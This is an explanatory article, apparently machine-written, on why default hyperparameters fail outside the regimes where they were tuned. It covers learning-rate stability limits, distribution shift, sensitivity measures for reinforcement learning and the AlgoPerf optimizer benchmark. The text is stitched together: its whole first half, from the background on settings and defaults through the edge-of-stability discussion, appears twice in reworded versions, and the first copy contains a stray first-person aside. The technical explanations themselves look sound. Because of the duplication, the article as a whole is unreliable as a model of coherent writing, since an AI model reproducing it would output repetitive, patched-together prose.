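# Default hyperparameters outside the range in which they were tuned

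## Background: settings, defaults and the range in which they were tested

Machine learning builds programs from examples. To make a spam filter, a programmer collects labelled messages and runs a training procedure, which adjusts numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's answers fit the labels. The procedure also needs settings that it does not learn from the data, such as how far to move the parameters at each adjustment and when to stop. These are called hyperparameters, and people or an automatic search choose them before training starts. Most hyperparameters in most projects keep their default, the value that applies when nobody chooses another. This is usually fine, but problems arise when the model grows, the data change, or the default was never tried on the task.

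### What training learns and what people set

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are, and its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, written η, scales the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every step is slow, so practitioners estimate it from a small sample of examples, whose number is called the batch size. Ruder (2016), in *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms*, explains that too small a learning rate makes training very slow, while too large a rate makes the loss bounce around its minimum or even diverge, meaning that it grows without limit.

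The learning rate is the most familiar hyperparameter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) counts the number of layers in a network and the functions inside it as hyperparameters too, since a person fixes them before the run. Deployed systems also have hyperparameters, such as the decision threshold, the score above which a classifier raises an alert.

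Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best, and it needs its own data. The builder fits the parameters on the training data, compares settings on validation data held back from training, and uses the test data once, at the end, to measure the result to report. The winner's validation score is unsuitable for reporting because choosing the highest score favors settings that scored well by chance. Suppose 100 settings each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the validation set has 400 examples. Chance shifts each measured accuracy by about two percentage points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 85%, but its accuracy on fresh data will be about 80%. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias and note that it grows with the number of settings tried. *EasyClassifier* (2026) describes a tool for researchers who do not program.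 The tool labels its table of validation scores "used only for choosing; slightly optimistic, do not report".

The training, validation and test sets usually come from the same collection, so a good test score is evidence of how well a model will do on new examples of the same kind, but it is little evidence of anything else.

### Where defaults come from

A default may come from a software library, a published paper or an earlier system that somebody copied. Ruder lists several for optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into steps. Most implementations of the optimizer Adagrad use a learning rate of 0.01 "and leave it at that". The suggested learning rate for RMSprop, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in an online lecture and never published, is 0.001. The default constants for the optimizer Adam come from its designers.

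It is often hard to tell how thoroughly default values have been tested. Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization*, credit library developers with extensive trials across many datasets. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, write that software packages usually supply defaults "in an often ad hoc or heuristic manner", and they propose a formal definition instead. Let R⁽ʲ⁾(θ) be the expected error of an algorithm with settings θ on dataset j. The best default over m datasets is then the θ that minimizes some summary, such as the mean or the median, of R⁽¹⁾(θ), …, R⁽ᵐ⁾(θ). Their study used 38 datasets, all of them two-class problems without missing values. The definition is a good one, and it also shows the limit of any default, which is a compromise over those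 m datasets and takes no account of the error on any other dataset.

The operating regime is the set of conditions in which a system runs: the task, data, model size, batch size, training length and numerical precision of the hardware. The tested range of a setting is the set of regimes in which someone has tried it and found that it worked. Defaults from the procedure of Probst and colleagues have a recorded tested range, but a typical library page gives only the default value.

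People still rely heavily on defaults. In *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research*, Simon, Kolyada and colleagues (2023) examined 2,000 code repositories that accompany research papers and found that researchers had left most of the available hyperparameters untouched. *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests some reasons, including that a proper search adds running time, complicates the code and requires expertise.

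Leaving a hyperparameter at its default is not obviously a mistake. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) compared tuning a hyperparameter with leaving it at its default on 59 datasets. For some hyperparameters the default did no worse, and sometimes it beat a search with few trials. *EasyClassifier* deliberately keeps developers' defaults, on the grounds that tuning on one small dataset adds another layer of selection and transfers poorly.

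*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary results for controllers trained from recorded behaviour in simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. On its scale, 0 is random play and 1 matches the recorded behaviour. Over 25 environments, the library's defaults scored 0.47 and full tuning scored 0.93. New defaults built from the best runs on other environments scored 0.70, so part of the gap arose because the library's defaults were poor, and part because no single value suits every environment.

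A hidden hyperparameter is a choice that affects results but that nobody presents as a setting, such as a constant in the code or a rule for deciding which run to report. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, had one in its neural networks. Training stopped once the loss had failed to improve for a set number of passes through the data, and the code fixed that number at 2. Version 0.20 made it a setting with a default of 10.

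A visible default can be almost as easy to miss as a hidden one. In a scikit-learn mailing list exchange that includes a reply from Mueller (2019, *LogisticRegression*), a user had written a logistic regression (a standard classifier) and got different answers from the library's version. The cause was a penalty on large parameters, which the library adds unless the user switches it off. The page for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* has a note about this, but a user has to read it to learn that there was a choice.

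### A default at the edge of its range

The simplest model that shows how a good default can fail has one parameter, w, and the loss f(w) = λw²/2. The curvature λ determines how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum at w = 0. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w by w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w. After t steps, the starting value is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. It shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive learning rate means η < 2/λ.

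Take a default of η = 0.1 and start from w = 1. The minimum is at zero.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Distance from the minimum after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 3,325 |

Suppose people have tried this default only on tasks with λ between 1 and 10. After 100 steps, the loss is below one billionth on every task. A plot of final loss across these tasks would look flat, and the learning rate would seem to need no tuning. But on a task with λ = 25, w changes sign and its magnitude grows by half at every step.

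The flat line did not show the stability limit at λ = 20. Convergence speed was misleading too. It increases as λ rises towards 10, where a single step lands exactly on the minimum, so a builder following that trend would have expected steeper tasks to do well. The tasks at λ = 1 and λ = 19 converge at the same rate, even though the second is close to the limit. Doubling η on the task with λ = 10 would have been a quick way to reveal the limit, because it gives a factor of exactly −1.

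Patterson and colleagues say that an experiment must test many values across a wide range, and possibly in several environments, to show convincingly that an algorithm is insensitive to a hyperparameter. They also treat a best result at the end of the range as a sign that the range was too narrow. Omi and colleagues checked for this by measuring whether their best tenth of runs had settings near a boundary of the search more often than runs in general. The median difference across algorithms was 0.1 percentage points. This is reassuring about the values they searched in the environments they used, but it doesn't cover other environments, which is where the failure in the quadratic example happens.

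A change of units can raise λ from 1 to 25. Suppose a linear model predicts a gemstone's price as w times its weight x, with half the mean squared error as its loss. The curvature λ is then the average of x², and each training step multiplies the distance from w to its best value by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. If the weights are in grams and the average x² is 1, then λ is 1 and the default is safe. If the same weights are recorded in carats, each x is five times larger, because a carat is a fifth of a gram. λ is then 25, and training diverges, even though the best-fitting line fits the data exactly as well as before.

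scikit-learn has had to deal with units in just this way. Its support vector machines, which classify examples by their similarity to others, have a setting γ that controls how fast similarity falls off with squared distance. The old default was 1 divided by the number of input features, whatever their units. Version 0.22 replaced it, as the earlier release notes had announced, "to account better for unscaled features". According to the page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC*, the new default also divides by the variance of the inputs. Multiply the inputs by 5 and γ falls by a factor of 25, which cancels the 25-fold growth in squared distances.

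Models with many parameters have a curvature in each direction, and the largest one limits the learning rate η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, both directions converge. At η = 0.11, the direction with curvature 1 still converges, but each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in the other direction by −1.2, so the run diverges.

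Neural networks are not quadratic, so the cut-off at 2/λ does not apply to them unchanged. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with gradients over the full dataset and tracked the largest curvature, which tended to climb until it reached 2/η. In one run with η = 0.01, it reached 200, after which the parameters began to oscillate and the loss spiked about 215 steps later, much as the quadratic predicts. The run then recovered, with the curvature staying near the limit and the loss falling unevenly over the long run. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives why the curvature should settle at 2/η. With small batches, the curvature does not level off at any fixed number. A network can therefore keep training after crossing a limit beyond which gradient descent on a quadratic would diverge, and its λ depends partly on training itself. This makes the limit harder to locate in advance,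 and I would not take it to mean that defaults are safer.

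## Background: settings, defaults and the range in which they were tested

Machine learning is a way of building programs from examples. To filter spam, a programmer collects labelled messages and runs a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's answers fit the labels. The procedure also needs some settings before it can start, such as how far to move the parameters at each adjustment and when to stop. These settings are called hyperparameters. People or an automatic search choose them, and training does not learn them from the data. Most hyperparameters in most projects keep their default, the value that applies when nobody chooses another. This is usually fine, but problems arise when the model grows, the data change, or the default was never tried on the task.

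### What training learns and what people set

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are. Its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, scales the step. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every step is slow, so practitioners estimate it from a small sample of examples, whose size is called the batch size. According to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (Ruder, 2016), too small a learning rate makes training very slow, while too large a rate makes the loss bounce around its minimum or even diverge (grow without limit).

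The learning rate is the most familiar hyperparameter, but *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) also counts the number of layers in a network and the functions inside it, because a person sets them before the run. Deployed systems have hyperparameters too, such as the decision threshold, the score above which a classifier raises an alert.

Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best. The builder fits the parameters on training data, compares settings on validation data held back from training, and uses the test data once, at the end, to measure the result to report. The winner's validation score is not a suitable substitute, because choosing the highest score favors settings that were lucky on the validation data. Suppose 100 settings are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the validation set has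 400 examples. Each measured accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about two percentage points by chance. If those errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 85% on the validation set but only about 80% on new data. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias and point out that it grows with the number of settings tried. *EasyClassifier* (2026) describes a tool for researchers who do not program, which labels its table of validation scores "used only for choosing; slightly optimistic, do not report".

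However, the three sets usually come from the same collection, so a good test score is evidence about little besides performance on new examples of the same kind.

### Where defaults come from

A default may come from a software library, a published paper or an earlier system that somebody copied. Ruder lists several for optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into steps. Most implementations of Adagrad use a learning rate of 0.01 "and leave it at that". The suggested learning rate for RMSprop, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in an online lecture and never published, is 0.001. Adam's default constants come from its designers.

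It is often hard to tell how much testing stands behind such numbers. Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization*, credit library developers with extensive trials across many datasets. But Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, write that software packages usually supply defaults "in an often ad hoc or heuristic manner". They propose a formal definition instead. Let R⁽ʲ⁾(θ) be the expected error of an algorithm with settings θ on dataset j. The best default over m datasets is the θ that minimizes a summary, such as the mean or median, of R⁽¹⁾(θ), …, R⁽ᵐ⁾(θ). Their own study used 38 datasets, all two-class problems without missing values. A default defined this way is a compromise over the m datasets used to choose it, and the formula does not account for its error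 on any other dataset.

The operating regime is the set of conditions in which a system runs: the task, the data, the model size, the batch size, the length of training and the numerical precision of the hardware. The tested range of a setting is the set of operating regimes in which someone has tried it and found that it worked. This range is at least recorded for defaults from the procedure of Probst and colleagues, while a typical library page gives only the default value.

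People still rely heavily on defaults. Simon, Kolyada and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research*, examined 2,000 code repositories that accompany research papers and found that researchers had left most of the available hyperparameters untouched. *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests some reasons, including that a proper search adds running time, complicates the code and requires expertise.

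Leaving a hyperparameter at its default is not obviously a mistake. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) compared tuning a hyperparameter with leaving it at its default on 59 datasets. For some hyperparameters the default did no worse, and sometimes it beat a search with few trials. *EasyClassifier* deliberately keeps developers' defaults, on the grounds that tuning on one small dataset adds another layer of selection and transfers poorly.

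*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary results for controllers trained from recorded behaviour in simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 matches the recorded behaviour. Over 25 environments, the library's defaults scored 0.47, defaults that the team rebuilt from the best runs on other environments scored 0.70, and full tuning scored 0.93. About half of the gap between the library's defaults and full tuning therefore came from the particular values in the library, and much of the rest probably arose because no single setting suits every environment.

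A hidden hyperparameter is a choice that affects results but that nobody presents as a setting, such as a constant in the code or a rule for deciding which run to report. The neural networks in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, had one. Training stopped once the loss had failed to improve for a set number of passes through the data, which was fixed at 2 in the code. Version 0.20 made this number a setting with a default of 10.

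Users can overlook a visible default almost as easily as a hidden one. Mueller (2019), in *LogisticRegression*, replied to an exchange on the scikit-learn mailing list about a user whose own logistic regression (a standard classifier) gave different answers from the library's. The cause was a penalty on large parameters, which the library adds unless the user switches it off. The page for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* has a note about this, but a user has to read it to learn that there was a choice.

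### A default at the edge of its range

The simplest model that shows how a good default fails has one parameter, w, and the loss f(w) = λw²/2. The curvature λ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w by w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w. After t steps, the starting value has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. It shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive learning rate means η < 2/λ.

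Take a default of η = 0.1 and start from w = 1. The minimum is at zero.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Distance from the minimum after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 3,325 |

Suppose everyone who has tried this default had a task with λ between 1 and 10. After 100 steps, each of them has a loss below one billionth. A plot of final loss against task would look flat, and the learning rate would seem not to need tuning. But on a task with λ = 25, w flips sign and its magnitude grows by half at every step.

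The flat line didn't show that convergence stops at λ = 20. Speed was misleading too, because convergence gets faster as λ rises towards 10, where a single step lands exactly on the minimum. A builder following that trend would have expected steeper tasks to do well. The tasks at λ = 1 and λ = 19 converge at the same rate, although λ = 19 is close to the limit. Doubling η on the task with λ = 10 would have been a quick way to find the limit, since each step then multiplies the distance from the minimum by exactly −1 and the task never converges.

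Patterson and colleagues argue that experimenters need to test many values across a wide range, and possibly in several environments, to show convincingly that an algorithm is insensitive to a hyperparameter. They also treat a best result at the end of the range as a sign that the range may have been too narrow. Omi and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often settings fell near a boundary of the search in their best tenth of runs and in runs overall. The median difference across algorithms was 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that their search ranges were wide enough for the environments they tested, but not that the ranges would suit an environment outside that collection, which is where the failure happens in the quadratic example.

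A change of units can be enough to raise λ to 25. Suppose a linear model predicts a gemstone's price as w times its weight x, with half the mean squared error as its loss. The curvature λ is then the average of x², and each training step multiplies the distance from w to its best value by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. If the weights are in grams and the average x² is 1, λ is 1 and the default is safe. If the same weights are recorded in carats, each a fifth of a gram, every x becomes five times larger, λ becomes 25 times larger, and training diverges. The best-fitting line still fits the data exactly as well as before.

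scikit-learn has had to deal with units in just this way. Its support vector machines, which classify examples by their similarity to others, have a setting γ that controls how fast similarity falls off with squared distance. The old default was 1 divided by the number of input features, whatever their units. Version 0.22 replaced it, "to account better for unscaled features" as the developers had put it when they announced the change. According to the page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC*, the new default also divides by the variance of the inputs. Multiply the inputs by 5 and γ falls by a factor of 25, which cancels the 25-fold growth in squared distances.

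Models with many parameters have a curvature for each direction, and the largest curvature limits the learning rate η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, both directions converge. At η = 0.11, the gentle direction still converges, but each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along the steep direction by −1.2, so the run diverges.

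The cut-off at 2/λ does not hold exactly for neural networks, because their loss is not quadratic. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with gradients over the full dataset and tracked the largest curvature, which tended to climb until it reached 2/η. In one run with η = 0.01, it reached 200, after which the parameters began to oscillate and the loss spiked about 215 steps later, much as the quadratic predicts. But the run then recovered, with the curvature staying near the limit and the loss falling unevenly over the long term. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives why the curvature should settle at that value. With small batches, the curvature does not level off at any fixed number. A network can therefore recover after crossing a limit beyond which training on a quadratic would diverge. Its λ also depends partly on training itself, which makes the limit harder to predict.

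### How a regime moves

In the carat example, the builder changed the regime by changing the units. Other changes to a system, such as adding momentum to gradient descent, can do so less visibly. Momentum carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. Cohen and colleagues give the largest curvature at which its two main forms stay stable on a quadratic as (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak's form and (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for Nesterov's. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, Polyak's form raises the limit from 20 to 38, while Nesterov's lowers it to about 13.6. A task with curvature λ = 15 therefore trains well without momentum but diverges if someone adds Nesterov's form without changing the learning rate.

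The conditions in which a system runs can also change without any action by its builder. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and tune a system and the data it receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of the inputs x and the outcome y, and researchers usually classify such changes by which part of that distribution changes.

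In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two social media platforms where a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either one, but the mix of posts differs. For the gem dealer, covariate shift could mean a new supplier whose stones are five times as heavy, at the same price per gram. The next retraining then runs at λ = 25, even though nobody has changed the code.

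In prior probability shift, or label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes while the signs of each outcome stay the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, during which the same symptoms indicate a higher chance of disease than before. If 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy people show a symptom, someone with the symptom has about a 15% chance of being sick when 1% of patients are sick, and a 67% chance when 10% are.

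Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome. The same survey's example is a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. Concept shift need not disturb training. In the gem model the curvature depends only on the weights of the stones, so if the price per gram doubles, a retrained model converges to the new price as smoothly as it did to the old one. A model that isn't retrained after the same change prices every stone at half its value.

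## Measuring how far one setting carries across tasks

The learning rate that worked for the gem model with data in grams made training diverge with data in carats. Most defaults lose less performance than this on a new task, and several research groups have tried to measure how much. Most of their measures compare the average performance over a list of tasks when the best setting is used for each task with the average when a single setting is used for all of them. The difference is the average performance lost by using a default.

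### The price of sharing a setting

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. Its algorithms have accumulated hyperparameters. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 3 in the 1989 algorithm Q-learning, 16 in its neural-network successor DQN, and 25 in Rainbow, an extension of DQN.

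Rewards from different environments have different units, so nobody can average them directly. Good settings earn orders of magnitude more in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, than in Swimmer, a simulated swimmer. Adkins and colleagues therefore rescale each environment by the range of scores they saw there. If p is the average reward a setting earned, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores in that environment, the normalized score is

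Γ = (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅).

If the percentiles are 100 and 2,100, an average reward of 1,600 becomes 0.75. The very best settings can score a little above 1.

Write Γ(e, h) for the normalized score of setting h in environment e. Adkins and colleagues define hyperparameter sensitivity as

Φ = meanₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ meanₑ Γ(e, h).

The first term picks the best setting in each environment and then averages. The second averages each setting over the environments and then picks the best. Φ can't be negative, because a separate choice for each environment does at least as well as a shared one.

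Take two environments and three settings.

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

When each environment is tuned separately, environment 1 uses setting A and environment 2 uses setting B, for a mean of 0.95. The best shared setting is C, with a mean of 0.70. Sensitivity is the difference, 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. C becomes the default although it is not the best choice in either environment.

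Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, use a ratio instead of the difference used by Adkins and colleagues. Their retention ratio is the score of the best shared setting divided by the score with separate tuning, here 0.70/0.95, or 74%. A ratio is easier to read than a difference, but it needs scores with a natural zero. Adding 1 to every score in the table leaves the sensitivity at 0.25 but raises retention to 87%. Kasimbeg and colleagues apply the ratio to training speeds, which have a natural zero, unlike percentile scores.

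Neither number measures how much work tuning would take, so Adkins and colleagues define effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be tuned separately for each environment, with the rest left at the best shared setting, to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. The 95% threshold is a convention, and users can change it.

Suppose each setting in the example is a learning rate and a momentum, with A at (0.1, 0.9), B at (0.001, 0.9) and C at (0.01, 0.9). The threshold is 95% of 0.95, or about 0.90. The builder can get from C to A in one environment and to B in the other by tuning only the learning rate, so the dimensionality is 1. Now suppose that B needs a momentum of 0.99 and that every untried combination scores badly. With momentum fixed at 0.9, the best available score in environment 2 is C's 0.7. The mean is then 0.85, below the threshold,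 so the builder has to tune both. The dimensionality is 2, though the sensitivity is still 0.25.

### A task that was not on the list

Suppose the builder ships C as the default, and a user brings a third environment in which A scores 0.2, B scores 0.9 and C scores 0.1. With separate tuning, the mean over all three environments is 0.93. The best shared setting is now B, with a mean of 0.70, so sensitivity falls slightly, to 0.23, and retention rises slightly, to 75%. By both measures, sharing one setting looks slightly easier than before, even though the default scores 0.1 in the new environment, where 0.9 was possible.

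The recalculation allows a new choice of the best shared setting for the longer list, but someone already running C doesn't get that choice. Sensitivity describes an algorithm on a particular list of tasks, so it doesn't predict how a given default will do on a task outside that list.

The dependence on the list also makes the measure easy to flatter. If the third environment is instead one where every setting scores 1.0, sensitivity drops from 0.25 to 0.17 with no change to the algorithm. Adkins and colleagues point out this weakness themselves, and note that normalizing the scores counteracts it somewhat. (Percentile scaling stretches the small differences that remain in an easy environment.)

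Testing how well a default carries over to new tasks requires choosing it on some tasks and running it on others. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, using four algorithms and six small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They ran every setting 250 times in every environment. They then simulated 10,000 experimenters, each of whom picked two of the six environments at random, chose the single setting that worked best across both, and used it on all six. This design mirrors real practice, such as an influential proposal to tune on five of the 57 games in the Atari suite.

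The results varied so much with the choice of the two environments that even the ranking of the four algorithms was unreliable. Performance was worst on Lunar Lander, the spacecraft problem, where settings chosen in other environments were "likely to cause worse-than-random performance", especially for DQN.

A default can also fail in an environment that was used to choose it. When Patterson and colleagues used all six environments to choose one setting for a variant of DQN, the best compromise did worse than random in Lunar Lander and in Cliff World, a small grid with a drop along one side. The method maximizes the mean score, so gains on four tasks can outweigh failure on two. The range in which a default is known to work may therefore exclude some of the tasks used to choose it. A table of scores for each task would reveal this, but a single average does not.

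Across the four algorithms, sharing a setting between environments lowered performance by up to almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was larger for the two simpler algorithms, which Patterson and colleagues attribute to having tried 72 settings for those and 48 for the neural networks. The more settings one tries, the better the best setting for each environment will look, so measured sensitivity also depends on how finely the experimenter searched.

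Maximization bias also inflates the measure. Suppose all settings of an algorithm are equally good in every environment, so its true sensitivity is zero. If someone runs 100 settings once in each of five environments, and chance shifts each score by about 0.1, the best setting in each environment will look about 0.25 too good. Averaging over the five environments shrinks the noise in the shared scores by a factor of √5, so the best shared setting will look only about 0.11 too good. The measured sensitivity is the difference, 0.14, which is entirely an artefact. Averaging 200 runs for each score would reduce the artefact to about 0.01.

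### Normalized advantages in PPO

Adkins and colleagues used 200 runs in a study of PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO trains two neural networks together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the actor does on average in that situation, and training makes actions with high advantages more likely.

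The size of the advantages depends on the units of the reward, but PPO's objective also includes a bonus for varied behaviour, with a weight τ. If rewards are a thousand times larger in one environment than in another, the same τ gives the bonus a thousandth of the relative weight there. Many implementations therefore normalize the advantages. The most common method takes each small batch of experience, subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Two other methods, from the DreamerV3 algorithm, divide by the gap between a high and a low percentile of recent returns. One of them sets a minimum divisor so that a tiny gap can't produce huge values. Like dividing scikit-learn's γ by the variance of the inputs, normalization was meant to let one setting, in this case τ and perhaps the learning rate, suit many environments.

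The experiment covered four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the actor and the critic, τ, and a constant λ that controls how far ahead the reward estimates extend. Five values of each make 625 settings. Adkins and colleagues ran each setting 200 times in each of five simulated bodies, for plain PPO and six versions with some form of normalization. That comes to over 4.3 million runs.

None of the six versions both raised the score that PPO reached with separate tuning and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalizing advantages raised both this tuned score and sensitivity. The tuned score rose by more than sensitivity with the batch method, but by less with both percentile methods.

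That last comparison matters a great deal to someone who will never tune. Sensitivity is the tuned score minus the best shared score, so when sensitivity rises by more than the tuned score, the best shared score falls. The batch method raised sensitivity by less than the tuned score, so it improved the best shared setting, and its higher sensitivity is no reason to avoid it. The percentile methods improved PPO for people who tune in every environment but made it worse for people who use one setting everywhere. A benchmark that reports only tuned scores would rank all three methods as improvements.

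The dimensionality results fit this. As more hyperparameters are tuned separately, the ranking of plain PPO and the percentile version without a floor reverses. The two percentile versions have similar profiles on sensitivity and tuned score, but the one with a floor does better when only a few hyperparameters are tuned. Some versions' scores level off after three of the four hyperparameters are tuned, while others' climb almost in a straight line, so leaving any hyperparameter at its shared value lowers the score.

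The other forms of normalization did little. Compressing the critic's targets with a logarithm lowered the tuned score, though reward sizes may have varied too little in these environments for the benefits of compression to show. Normalizing the observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

Adkins and colleagues repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different environment each time, and the versions mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. This is decent evidence that no single environment produced the result, but weaker evidence about other kinds of environments, since all five involve simulated bodies learning to move in the same simulator. Adkins and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find so much sensitivity among such similar tasks, and it might well be greater across a more varied set.

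The team dropped any setting that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged the others over only the runs that didn't diverge. A setting that diverged in one run out of twelve would therefore be kept, and its average wouldn't reflect the failure. This is a reasonable way to handle runs without a usable score when comparing algorithms, but someone choosing a default would want to count the diverged runs.

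### One optimizer setting for nine workloads

AlgoPerf is a benchmark for training algorithms from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. It has nine workloads, each with a fixed dataset, model, target score and time budget. The tasks include predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, recognizing images and speech, predicting the properties of molecules, translating, and modelling text. On the self-tuning leaderboard, each entry must use one configuration for all nine workloads, apart from the batch size, which makes it close to a contest for the best default.

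Kasimbeg and colleagues report results for 13 entries. The winner, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW, reached the target on six workloads. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, within the time allowed.

Leaderboard entries reflect the skill of whoever chose their settings, so the team also ran a more systematic comparison. They tried 100 settings of each of four optimizers on all nine workloads. The optimizers were NAdamW, a variant of Adam with Nesterov momentum; Muon, which transforms the updates of whole weight matrices; AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of past gradients; and DiLoCo, which wraps an outer optimizer around an ordinary inner one.

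The score for a workload is the time budget divided by the time needed to reach the target. A run that finishes exactly on time scores 1, and one that takes half the time scores 2. For runs that did not reach the target, the team fitted a curve to their progress and extrapolated the time needed. A run that would need more than twice the budget scores 0.

| Optimizer | Separate setting per workload | Best shared setting | Retention | Settings that failed |
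|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% | 1% |
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% | 85% |

Every optimizer lost at least a third of its speed when it used one setting for all tasks. Muon lost more than AdEMAMix in absolute terms (1.05 against 0.82), but AdEMAMix lost a larger fraction of its speed. The order of NAdamW and DiLoCo also depends on which measure is used. Neither measure identifies the best default. Muon retains a smaller fraction of its speed than DiLoCo, but its best shared setting is still faster (0.927 against 0.786) because Muon was much faster to begin with. For choosing an optimizer that won't be retuned, the relevant column of the table is the third, not the fourth.

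A setting failed if its mean score over the nine workloads was 0.20 or less, which means its scores added up to at most 1.8. A run that reaches the target in time scores at least 1, so a failed setting did so on at most one workload. By this standard DiLoCo looks very safe, and the report calls it the most robust of the four.

DiLoCo's result may simply reflect its narrow search ranges. The team searched inner learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.001, a factor of about three, whereas the range spanned a factor of 500 for NAdamW and 10,000 for AdEMAMix. DiLoCo's outer learning rate and momentum also had narrow ranges, and its inner momentum was fixed. Almost any setting will work if it is drawn from a range already narrowed to good values. Kasimbeg and colleagues mention the number of hyperparameters as a confounding factor, but the width of the ranges is probably at least as important. Width also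 affects retention, because a narrow search may miss the best setting for an unusual workload, which makes the shared setting look better by comparison.

The learning rates show why sharing one setting across workloads hurts performance. For each workload, the team took the best 5% of settings (five settings) and recorded the range of their learning rates. With NAdamW, the ranges for two speech recognition models barely overlapped. Both models train on the same recordings, so changing the model was enough to shift the good learning rates almost entirely. With AdEMAMix, the range for MRI reconstruction barely overlapped those of three other workloads and did not overlap those of two more.

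Five points give only a rough estimate of a range. Even if the learning rate had no effect, the ranges of two independent sets of five would fail to overlap in about 1 in 126 comparisons, and nine workloads give 36 pairs to compare for each optimizer. One non-overlapping pair would therefore not be surprising. Two that involve the same workload, along with three pairs that barely overlap, are harder to attribute to chance.

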